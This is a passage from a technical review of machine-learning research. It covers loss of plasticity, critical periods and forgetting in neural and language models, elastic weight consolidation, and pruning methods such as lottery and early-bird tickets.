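| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
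| ResNet-18, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | CIFAR-10 | 40.5 | 39.6 |

The accuracies are low by modern standards because these runs used a constant learning rate of 0.001 and no data augmentation. The critical-period control used the same learning rate. Logistic regression lost little or nothing from a warm start. Its loss is convex, so training leads towards the same solution from any starting point. In the ResNets, even a few epochs on half the data lowered final accuracy, although that half contained no false labels or blurred images.

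Ash and Adams then tried every combination of three learning rates, up to 0.1, and four batch sizes. Some warm-started ResNets now did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also correlated little with their starting weights. Ash and Adams conclude that these networks had "forgotten" the first round of training.

The same may be true of Pawlak's recovered networks. With a reset learning rate and 160 epochs of clean data, a damaged network gets everything that a new network needs to learn the task. Its recovery shows that the damaged weights are a usable starting point, but not that the network reorganised while keeping what it had learned, which is what we would want to know about plasticity. Measuring how far the weights moved, or how many epochs the network needed compared with a new one, could show whether it did.

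A gentler remedy suggests that a complete restart isn't always necessary. Ash and Adams's "shrink and perturb" multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before the next round of training:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\theta_i + \text{noise}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the shrinkage factor, not the strength of an EWC penalty. In a simple network without constants or batch normalisation, shrinking the weights leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the network less confident. For example, the logistic unit with a weight of 4.6 gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and halving the weight lowers that to 0.91. The answer is still right, but the slope of the loss on that example is about nine times as large, so the example again affects how the weight changes.

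This matters because a warm-started network has already fitted the old images. Ash and Adams found that new images produced much larger gradients than old ones, and that shrinking and perturbing the weights made the gradients more similar in size. The network then generalised about as well as a fresh one and still learned faster. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that a version of this method substantially reduced the loss from warm-starting, and that adding weight decay and data augmentation reduced it further.

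### Losing the ability to learn

Warm-started networks usually fit their new training data well but have trouble with images outside the training set. A network trained on a long sequence of tasks can also lose the ability to fit new training data at all. Researchers call both problems "loss of plasticity".

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) tested for this by turning ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two classes apart, with 600 training images and 100 test images per class. It trained for 250 epochs on each pair before moving to the next. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves. As Prakash and colleagues note, the network received a new final layer for every task. The decline must therefore come from the earlier layers.

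This decline can occur without an early deficit, so it is not a critical period like the one in the blur experiments. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* adds that small networks often lose the ability to fit new data after prolonged training, whereas modern networks in warm-starting experiments generally do not. Early data can therefore have lasting effects on a network that can still learn.

The two problems may share one cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity to a falling effective learning rate, which shrinks as the weights grow even if the nominal rate stays fixed. Raising the effective rate again restored many of the conditions for learning new features that earlier studies had found at the start of training.

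A constant learning rate doesn't guarantee constant plasticity. In the control by Achille and colleagues, the weights could have grown during training, making each step smaller relative to them, although weight decay would have limited this. Recording the size of the weights would have helped to distinguish a falling effective learning rate from a change in what the network had learned.

### Learning a second language

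People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood. They also rarely lose their first language if they move away as adults, whereas children can lose theirs almost completely. Some researchers attribute both facts to the maturing brain, and others to learning itself. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) used language models to test whether learning alone is enough to produce both effects.

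They trained two kinds of model from scratch. GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and RoBERTa, with 125 million, fills in missing tokens. The languages were English and either German or Finnish. Each language had about 600 million tokens of subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, and the models usually trained on it for six epochs. The tests measured how well a model predicted new text, whether it preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and how well it performed on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

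| Order of training | Result in the second language | Result in the first language |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Slightly worse than learning it after the first | Learned as well as the second |
| First language, then second | Good, though below a model trained on that language alone | Almost entirely forgotten |
| First language, then both | Worse than the row above for GPT-2, better for RoBERTa | Retained |
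| First language, then second with an EWC penalty | Much worse | Partly retained |

Without the EWC penalty, the models showed neither effect seen in humans. They learned the second language no worse when they started it late, and they forgot their first language as soon as they stopped training on it. Training for 48 epochs per language, which might have established the first language more firmly, did not stop the models from losing much of it. With this longer training, they reached nearly the same result in the second language whether they started it early or late.

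Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods are not a necessary consequence of successful learning. They qualify this by noting that they restarted the learning rate when the second language began. Restarting the rate is standard practice in fine-tuning, but it also repaired most of the damage in Pawlak's networks. The experiment shows that a late start need not be harmful, though it didn't test what would happen if the rate continued to fall.

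The comparison between early and late learners is also uneven, because only the model that learned the languages together had to keep both. The model that learned them one after the other could forget the first. A fairer comparison would use models with equal skill in the first language. The third row of the table comes closer, but its models had more training on the first language, and the results differ between GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

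Training first on a different language is also quite different from training first on blurred images. Blur removes fine detail that the network will need later, while German text has grammar, word order and long-range connections, much of which can help a model learn English. In a further experiment with eleven first languages, even training on Java code first helped models with English grammar more than training on most natural languages did. Critical periods may therefore depend on whether the early data lack something essential, and an ordinary first language may not lack much.

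### Using EWC to create a critical period

Constantinescu and colleagues then added an EWC penalty when the models switched languages. They computed Fisher scores on the first language by sampling ten labels per prediction from the model's own probabilities, so the scores estimate the true Fisher information. The penalty produced both human-like effects, as the models kept part of their first language and learned the second much less well.

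More training on the second language did not solve the problem. Even with 48 epochs, the models stopped improving early, at a level that depended on the strength of the EWC penalty. The penalty changes where the weights settle, while a lower learning rate would only slow the models' progress.

The balance between the two languages depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$. Constantinescu and colleagues used 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa because these values gave about equal performance in both languages. A much weaker penalty let the models forget the first language, and a much stronger one prevented almost all learning of the second. Matching the first-language performance of a model trained only on that language raised the loss on the second by about 1.5. Since the loss is a negative log probability, this increase means the typical probability of a correct token falls by a factor of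 about 4.5.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues protected weights to preserve old knowledge, which also made those weights less available for new knowledge. This is the most direct link between research on forgetting and research on critical periods. If the two languages need different values for the same high-scoring weight, no setting can satisfy both, so preserving the first language leaves the network less able to learn the second.

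However, the experiment shows only that protecting weights can produce these effects, not that critical periods arise this way in ordinary training, which has no EWC penalty. A high Fisher score means that the output responds strongly to a weight, so new data that contradict the output can produce a large gradient on that weight. Without EWC, the score doesn't protect the weight, so resistance to change has to come from something else, such as a low learning rate or, in Kleinman and colleagues' linear networks, the lack of any remaining error.

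The results also provide little evidence about whether the scores identified the right weights. A penalty that protected every weight equally would probably preserve the first language at the expense of the second too. A better test would compare the two penalties at the same level of skill in the first language to see which left the model better at the second. It would also help to introduce the penalty at different times. Constantinescu and colleagues added it at only one point, after training on the first language was complete, so their experiment imitates the end of a critical period but doesn't test when that end should come.

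In a small follow-up, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) trained a two-layer GPT-2 with about 7 million parameters on English and then on German or Finnish. EWC reduced the Fisher-weighted change in the weights by about 6%, but it reduced the unweighted distance they moved by less than 1%. The model's representations of sentences in its two main layers were nearly the same with and without EWC.

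The penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. Benymon and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ of 20 as the earlier GPT-2 experiment, but with a far smaller model, fewer than 2,500 training sentences per language and only 70 training steps in English. Multiplying $\lambda$ by the Fisher-weighted change gives a penalty of about 0.007 at the end of training, whereas an ordinary language-model loss is several units. They also ran each condition only once and did not measure language ability. We can therefore learn more from the study about how poorly a value of $\lambda$ transfers between models than about EWC's effect on bilingual learning.

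### A forgotten language can leave traces

Constantinescu and colleagues found that first-language performance dropped less on tests that allowed fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning gave the models another chance to learn the language. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested such relearning directly in speech-to-text models.

The researchers designed their model to imitate children who lose their first language after adoption into another country. It had 109 million parameters and trained on French, German or English, with about 1,000 hours of speech for each language. They first trained it on one language, then switched abruptly to another. They did not lower the learning rate late in training, so a shrinking rate could not explain why anything from the first language survived.

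When a model's training switched from German to French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German sentence fell to 25.9% within 4,000 steps. It would have scored 25.4% with unrelated audio, so it was making almost no use of the German speech. It learned French quickly and reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of steps. As in the text models, learning one language first did no lasting harm to the second.

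Yet the model relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had learned English before French, so most of the advantage came from having learned German specifically. Hetherington and Seidenberg found the same kind of hidden retention in much smaller networks.

To find the source of the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between models trained with and without German. Swapping the first four of the twelve audio-processing layers reduced the advantage most. Those layers also contained the clearest traces of the lost language in other tests. The researchers argue that later layers depend on the features in the early ones, so training tends to reuse the early features and rewrite the later ones.

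This account fits the smooth first-layer filters that remained after early blur. In both cases the lowest layers kept traces of the early data. Features tuned to German helped the speech model relearn German and did no measurable harm to its French, but filters tuned to blur were associated with poor accuracy on sharp images. Early data can therefore leave lasting traces without causing lasting damage. Whether it causes damage may depend on whether the early features are also useful for the later task.

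The layer exchange is more informative about importance than a Fisher score alone, because it measures what a group of weights contributes to relearning. But it swaps whole groups of layers, so it doesn't identify the individual weights that hold the trace. The exchanged parts also needed a short period of retraining before they worked together.

### When more evidence doesn't restore a rule

Some losses seem harder to prevent or reverse. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on ordinary web text. By step 925, it had learned to follow a girl's name with "she" in 94% of test sentences. The kind of data did not change, but by step 3,500 a more frequent pattern had replaced this rule. The model now almost always favored "he", which is more common in the text overall.

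Li and Sreedhar trained new models on web text with extra examples of the rule. They added these at up to three times the rate at which supporting examples occurred in a collection of simple stories where the rule normally survived, but no model recovered the rule in a way that passed their checks. Putting all the extra examples before the usual point of collapse also failed. One model kept the rule while the examples continued and lost it after they stopped.

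These results don't establish permanent damage in the sense of the blur experiments. The examples were present from early in training, and when they were spread evenly, only about a third came after the point where the collapse usually happens, so the experiment tests prevention as much as repair. Li and Sreedhar did not try resetting the learning rate after the collapse. In publicly available models, the same collapse was deepest in the smallest ones and absent by 410 million parameters, so limited size may explain part of the problem.

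Work on the order of training data also finds weaker effects at larger sizes. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in four different orders. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases. Sorting the data made training more stable in small models, but the differences between orders were smaller at 410 million parameters. None of the orders removed essential information from early training, so this is only indirect evidence about critical periods.

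### Can a language model train for too long?

Fine-tuning usually works better on a model with more pretraining, which is another reason to doubt that early learning always makes later learning worse. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the version with 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

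Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B versions came from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so later versions differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of data. To remove that difference, they trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

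When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. They call this "progressive sensitivity". The rise in loss under small random noise reflects curvature, so the result suggests that curvature increases with longer pretraining.

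In contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that their language models became less sensitive to random changes as training went on. Differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Springer and colleagues compared finished models, each with its learning rate lowered to zero, and trained some of them on thousands of tokens per parameter. The final drop in the learning rate may itself raise curvature. Nobody has measured both effects in the same models, so it is unclear whether sensitivity normally rises or falls during pretraining.

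A two-layer linear network shows how longer pretraining can increase forgetting. Suppose pretraining requires a feature at strength 1 and fine-tuning requires the same feature at strength 3. If pretraining stops before the network learns the feature, its strength stays near zero even during fine-tuning, because the weights that carry it are too small to grow in time. The squared error on the pretraining task is then 1. If pretraining continues until the network learns the feature, fine-tuning can raise its strength to 3, and the error on the pretraining task becomes $(3-1)^2 = 4$.

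But the network with less pretraining also fails to learn the new task, on which its squared error is 9, compared with zero for the overtrained network. In this example, the overtrained network is the more plastic of the two, and it forgets more as a result. This is nearly the opposite of a critical period, in which the network resists change. The phrase "harder to fine-tune" covers both a network that learns the new task poorly and one that learns it but loses old abilities.

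Smaller fine-tuning steps or a penalty on change can reduce the forgetting, but they may limit what the model learns, just as a stronger EWC penalty does. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on each new task, some small models with very long pretraining became worse. On two classification tasks, they became worse at both the new task and predicting the original kind of text, while on other tasks only the text prediction declined.

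How a model is pretrained can matter as much as how long it is pretrained. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. Some models that performed worse than others at the end of pretraining outperformed them after fine-tuning. Low loss at the end of pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's weights are a good starting point for learning something else.

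## How early in training can the important weights be identified?

Achille and colleagues argue that the connections a network will rely on are set early in training. If so, a good importance score should identify those connections long before training ends. Pruning can test this without a second task or corrupted images, by deleting weights and using the resulting damage to judge the score.

### What it costs to delete a weight

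Deleting weight $i$ changes it by $-\theta_i$. Putting this change into $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$ gives

$$\text{cost} \approx \tfrac12 F_i\,\theta_i^2$$

The cost depends on the weight's size as well as its sensitivity, and the two can give opposite rankings:

| Fisher score | Value of the weight | Cost of deleting it | Cost of moving it by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |

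EWC would protect the first weight, and pruning would keep the second. Both choices make sense because training on a new task could move the first weight a long way, while deleting it would change it by only 0.01.

Unlike the raw Fisher score, the estimated rise in loss from removing a weight doesn't change when the weights are rescaled, so a program can rank weights from different layers in one list. But the formula is accurate only for small changes to the weights. For the logistic unit's weights of 0, 2.2 and 4.6, it gives rises of 0, 0.22 and 0.10, while the actual rises are 0, 0.59 and 0.68. It is right about the zero weight but puts the other two in the wrong order.

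Other weights can also make up for a deleted one. *Fishers for Free?* gives the cost if they adjust as well as they can:

$$\frac{\theta_i^2}{2\,[F^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have Fisher scores of 1, with an off-diagonal entry of 0.9. Deleting one raises the loss by 0.5 if the other stays fixed, but by only 0.095 if the other adjusts. Many pruning experiments retrain the network after deleting weights, so they test whether it can learn to do without those weights rather than how much it relied on them when they were deleted.

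The same paper used the simpler formula to prune VGG-13, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. With 25%, 50% or 75% of the weights removed, Fisher scores did much better than random choice, and the Squisher, which reuses Adam's squared gradients, did only slightly worse than Fisher scores.

Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, applied the same idea to whole channels in language models. A channel is one intermediate unit in a feed-forward layer, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. If $u$ is the channel's activation and $s$ is the slope of the loss with respect to it, deleting the channel increases the loss by an estimated $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(us)^2]$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of channels in a typical layer accounted for 58.7% of the layer's total on this score. In a separate comparison of possible scores, the top 1% accounted for 40.2% of the total on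 this score but only 3.2% on the squared slope alone, so measuring only sensitivity would have missed most of the concentration.

When Cherilyn and Safaai removed half of all channels, including the top ones, the model's perplexity rose from 6.2 to more than 800,000. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so at 6.2 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.) Removing the same number of other channels did far less damage. However, the top channels depended heavily on the text used to find them. When two lists came from different sources, such as web text, code or scientific papers, the channels they had in common made up about 6% of the combined set, which means that the lists shared only about one channel in nine.

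### Lottery tickets

A trained network can often lose most of its weights without losing accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the surviving weights could have learned the task on their own. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network random initial weights and save a copy.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Delete a fixed share of the smallest remaining weights.
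4. Return the others to their saved initial values, and train again.

Each round of training the network, pruning it and resetting the remaining weights to their initial values removes more weights. Frankle and Carbin call the smaller network a winning ticket if it trains as quickly as the full network and matches its accuracy. They hypothesise that every large, randomly initialised network contains one.

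"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tested pruned networks, called winning tickets, whose remaining weights were reset to their initial values and retrained. In LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on the MNIST digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights, left after about 15 rounds of pruning, matched the full network's accuracy. In small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, tickets improved accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points.

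The initial values mattered too. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random values, LeNet began to lose accuracy with 21% of its weights left, whereas the original ticket kept its accuracy until only 2.9% were left. The connections were therefore useful partly because of their random initial values, much as chance decides which pathway becomes dominant in a deep linear network.

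Still, the procedure chooses weights by their size at the end of training and then resets them to their earlier values, so this doesn't show that anyone could have identified the ticket at the start.

### Larger networks need a short head start

The original procedure failed on larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that tickets returned to their initial values did no better there than equally small networks chosen at random:

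| Network and dataset | Weights kept | Full network's accuracy (%) | Ticket from initial values (%) | Random pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

VGG-16's ticket beat random pruning, but it did no better than the same connections with new random values, which reached 91.0%.

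The remedy was to return the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, which is called rewinding. To explain why this works, Frankle and colleagues tested when a network's course becomes settled. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions and measured the error $\mathcal{E}$ along the straight line between them:

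$$\text{instability} = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1)+\mathcal{E}(W_2)\big)$$

They called the network stable if this was below two percentage points.

A network with two weights shows why such a line can cross a region of high error. Suppose the weights' product should be 1. Both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are perfect solutions, but the point halfway between them is $(0, 0)$, where the product is 0. If the weights start very close to zero, random noise in the first steps can decide which solution training reaches. Once both weights have grown to 0.3, the two copies will end at $(1, 1)$, and the line between them has no barrier.

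Most of the networks were unstable at the start. The point at which they became stable, as a share of total training, was:

| Network | Full network | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

Tickets became stable and reached the full network's accuracy at nearly the same rewinding points. Randomly pruned versions of these networks never became stable or reached full accuracy.

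The learning rate affects the timing. With a lower rate, ResNet-20's ticket was stable from the start and matched the full network's accuracy with only 8.6% of the weights, although at that rate the full network reached only 88.8% accuracy instead of 91.7%. Frankle and colleagues also restarted the learning-rate schedule after making the copies and trained them for the full length. Instability was the same, so stability isn't just a result of having less training left. Early blur damage seems less permanent by comparison, since Pawlak found that restarting the learning rate repaired most of it.

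### Choosing weights at the start

Rewinding shows that a suitable set of weights exists early in training, but the procedure identifies it only after training the network. Several methods try to choose the weights before training begins. SNIP scores each weight by $|g_i\theta_i|$, where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. This score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss changes if the weight is deleted. It is usually nonzero in an untrained network but vanishes at a minimum, so estimates for trained networks use curvature instead. SynFlow uses no training data and scores each weight by the strength of the paths that run through it.

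Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared these methods with deleting the smallest weights after training. The table gives the share of weights each method could remove before accuracy fell below the full network's:

| Network and dataset | Random, at the start | SynFlow, at the start | SNIP, at the start | Smallest weights, after training |
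|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the early methods kept full accuracy beyond the point where random pruning also worked.

They then randomly shuffled each method's choice of weights within every layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Giving the kept weights new random initial values did not reduce accuracy either. The methods were therefore useful for choosing how many weights to keep in each layer, but not for choosing which ones. Shuffling did reduce accuracy when the choice came from a trained network. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling and reinitializing after pruning at initialization barely change the distribution of the kept weights' values, which may be why accuracy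 does not fall.

The pruning scores improved as training went on, but slowly. Pruning with them later gave higher accuracy and made the results more sensitive to shuffling, while random pruning did equally badly at any time. On ResNet-20, deleting the smallest weights at step 25,000 did only as well as using a ticket chosen after training and rewound to step 1,000. The corresponding steps were 26,000 and 2,000 on VGG-16, and 36,000 and 1,000 on ResNet-18.

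Either the network early in training doesn't contain enough information to identify the right weights, or these scores fail to use it. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) provides evidence that the scores fail to use the information. Arora and Teuscher trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 7.5 of 160 epochs, froze its weights, and searched for a good set to keep. The search gives each weight a probability of being kept and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent, so that the pruned network's outputs stay close to the full network's. It therefore accounts for interactions between weights, which scoring each weight separately ignores.

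The search found a network that trained to 80.3% accuracy with only 1.44% of the weights left, compared with 80.9% for a ticket chosen with hindsight and 67.7% for SNIP. It used about a tenth as much training as the hindsight method, and shuffling which weights it kept lowered accuracy. Shuffling also lowered accuracy when the search was run on the untrained network, so even random initial weights contain some information about which ones to keep.

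The comparison with SNIP isn't entirely fair, because SNIP chose its weights before training and the search chose them at epoch 7.5. At this level of pruning, even the best method falls more than ten points short of the accuracy that a full ResNet-20 usually reaches. The result shows that an early choice can be nearly as good as a late one, but it doesn't show that a network can do without the other 98.56% of its weights. The search also hasn't made early selection routine, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes identifying tickets before training as still impractical.

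### Early-bird tickets

Pruning whole channels seems to work earlier in training than pruning single weights. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Drawing early-bird tickets*, scored each channel of an image classifier by its learned batch-normalisation scaling factor. After every epoch, they marked each channel to be kept or pruned and calculated the fraction of marks that had changed since the previous epoch. Once this fraction had stayed below 0.1 for five epochs, they pruned the network and continued training the smaller one.

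The table gives accuracy after removing half the channels at different epochs and then retraining, in per cent:

| Network and dataset | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| PreResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 69.1 | 69.7 |
| PreResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 71.5 |

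You et al. found that channels chosen at epoch 10 or 20 were at least as good as those chosen at the end of training. A high initial learning rate helped. When training started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, VGG-16 reached only 66.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with channels chosen at epoch 10, compared with 69.7% with channels chosen at the end. Early pruning reduced accuracy more clearly on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 73.4% with half its channels removed.

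You et al. cite Achille et al.'s work on critical periods to support the idea that important connections emerge early. *OrthoReg* (2020) also uses that work to justify its own importance score for early-bird tickets, and *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) extends the method to diffusion models.

However, these results are weaker evidence about individual channels than they seem. The CIFAR-10 results differ by less than a point, so a network that loses half its channels may recover well whichever ones it keeps. The main comparison includes four other pruning methods but no random choice of channels, and giving the kept channels new random weights usually made little difference. The lists also became almost constant after about epoch 80, when the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten, so they may have stopped changing just because the training steps were smaller.

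### Language models

The strongest recent pruning results for language models use scores that come from the optimiser. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the Fisher score with Adam's running average of squared gradients, $v_i$, and rank all the weights in a model by $\tfrac12 v_i\theta_i^2$. They gradually remove the lowest-ranked weights while the model continues to train. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text (lower is better), which is 5.47 without pruning.

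| Weights removed | Gradual pruning with Adam scores | Smallest weights removed at once, then retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.52 | 7.72 |
| 90% | 11.60 | 13.18 |
| 95% | 13.48 | 20.52 |
| 99% | 19.67 | 50.40 |

With the same amount of retraining, the gradual method is much better than the other when very few weights remain. But the methods differ in both score and schedule, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Adam scores contribute. At 99% pruning, the average loss per token is still about 1.3 higher than in the full model.

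Other evidence suggests that size alone is a poor guide to a weight's importance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) studied language models in which removing a handful of weights ruins the output. In OLMo-1B, the largest such weights had a magnitude of 0.83. Qwen2.5-1.5B has weights as large as 1.20, but removing its largest ones did no harm.

Jang and colleagues scored weights during training, but only while retraining finished models. Their formula leaves out the first-order term because the slope of the loss should be small by then. Early in pretraining the slope isn't small, which also makes Adam's average a less reliable measure of sensitivity. Synaptic Intelligence collects its scores during training, but Kutalev compared those scores with Fisher information without deleting any weights. So it remains unclear whether scores from the first few per cent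 of pretraining would identify the weights that a finished language model needs.

Evidence from pretraining suggests that the pattern of importance in language models takes time to form. In OLMo-2-7B, Cherilyn and Safaai found that importance became more concentrated in the top channels as pretraining went on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through about 4 trillion tokens and measured how consistently the model reused the same components for each task. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the later drop came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, roughly 2% to 10% of the way through training. Reuse on some tasks changed again at the end, when the developers switched to selected data and lowered the learning rate. This measure doesn't track whether the same components stay important between checkpoints,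 but it shows that the model was still reorganising well after the first few per cent of training.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) found that screening sparse autoencoders after 5% of training identified many of their best features, though those features still needed the rest of training to reach their final quality. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to describe another network's activity in terms of separate features. A correlation that tracks how distinct the features have become rose from 0.03 near the start to 0.41 after 5% of training and 0.88 by the end.

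### Tickets and critical periods on one timetable

Most of the detailed timing evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where training usually lasts about 160 epochs. Converted to epochs, the main results line up as follows:

| Event | Network | Approximate epoch |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket chosen with hindsight can train to full accuracy from here | ResNet-20 | 1 |
| The full network becomes stable to the order of the data | ResNet-20 | 5 |
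| Channels chosen now work as well as those chosen at the end | VGG-16, PreResNet-101 | 10–20 |
| A 40-epoch blur does most harm if it begins here | Achille and colleagues' network | 30 |
| Damage from blur since the start becomes lasting | Achille and colleagues' network | 40–60 |
| Deleting the smallest weights works as well as a ticket rewound to step 1,000 | ResNet-20 | 60 |

A network can therefore contain a good ticket, and even be stable, yet remain vulnerable to lasting harm from blur for dozens more epochs. These results are compatible because the ticket experiments never change what the images contain. A rewound ticket still gets about 99% of its training on clear images, and the stability test changes only the order of the images and the small random alterations made to them. The right connections may be in place by epoch 1, but the rest of training still has to set their values,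 and blur can spoil them.

The times in the last two rows are close, which might suggest that a network becomes hard to repair at about the time its important weights can be identified. But the networks, learning-rate schedules and definitions all differ, so the match may be a coincidence. None of these studies measured when both happen in the same network. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) came closest. It varied the examples a network saw in a short first phase of training and then tested the resulting tickets, but it selected among ordinary training examples and did not corrupt them.

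A direct test would start two copies of a network from the same early point, blur the images for one of them until epoch 60, and then finish training both on clear images. If the two copies ended up with different tickets, the blur would have changed which weights matter. If the tickets were mostly the same but the blurred copy was still less accurate, the damage would be in the weights' values. Training the unblurred copy's ticket through the same blur would help separate these explanations, because pruning would already have determined which connections it keeps.
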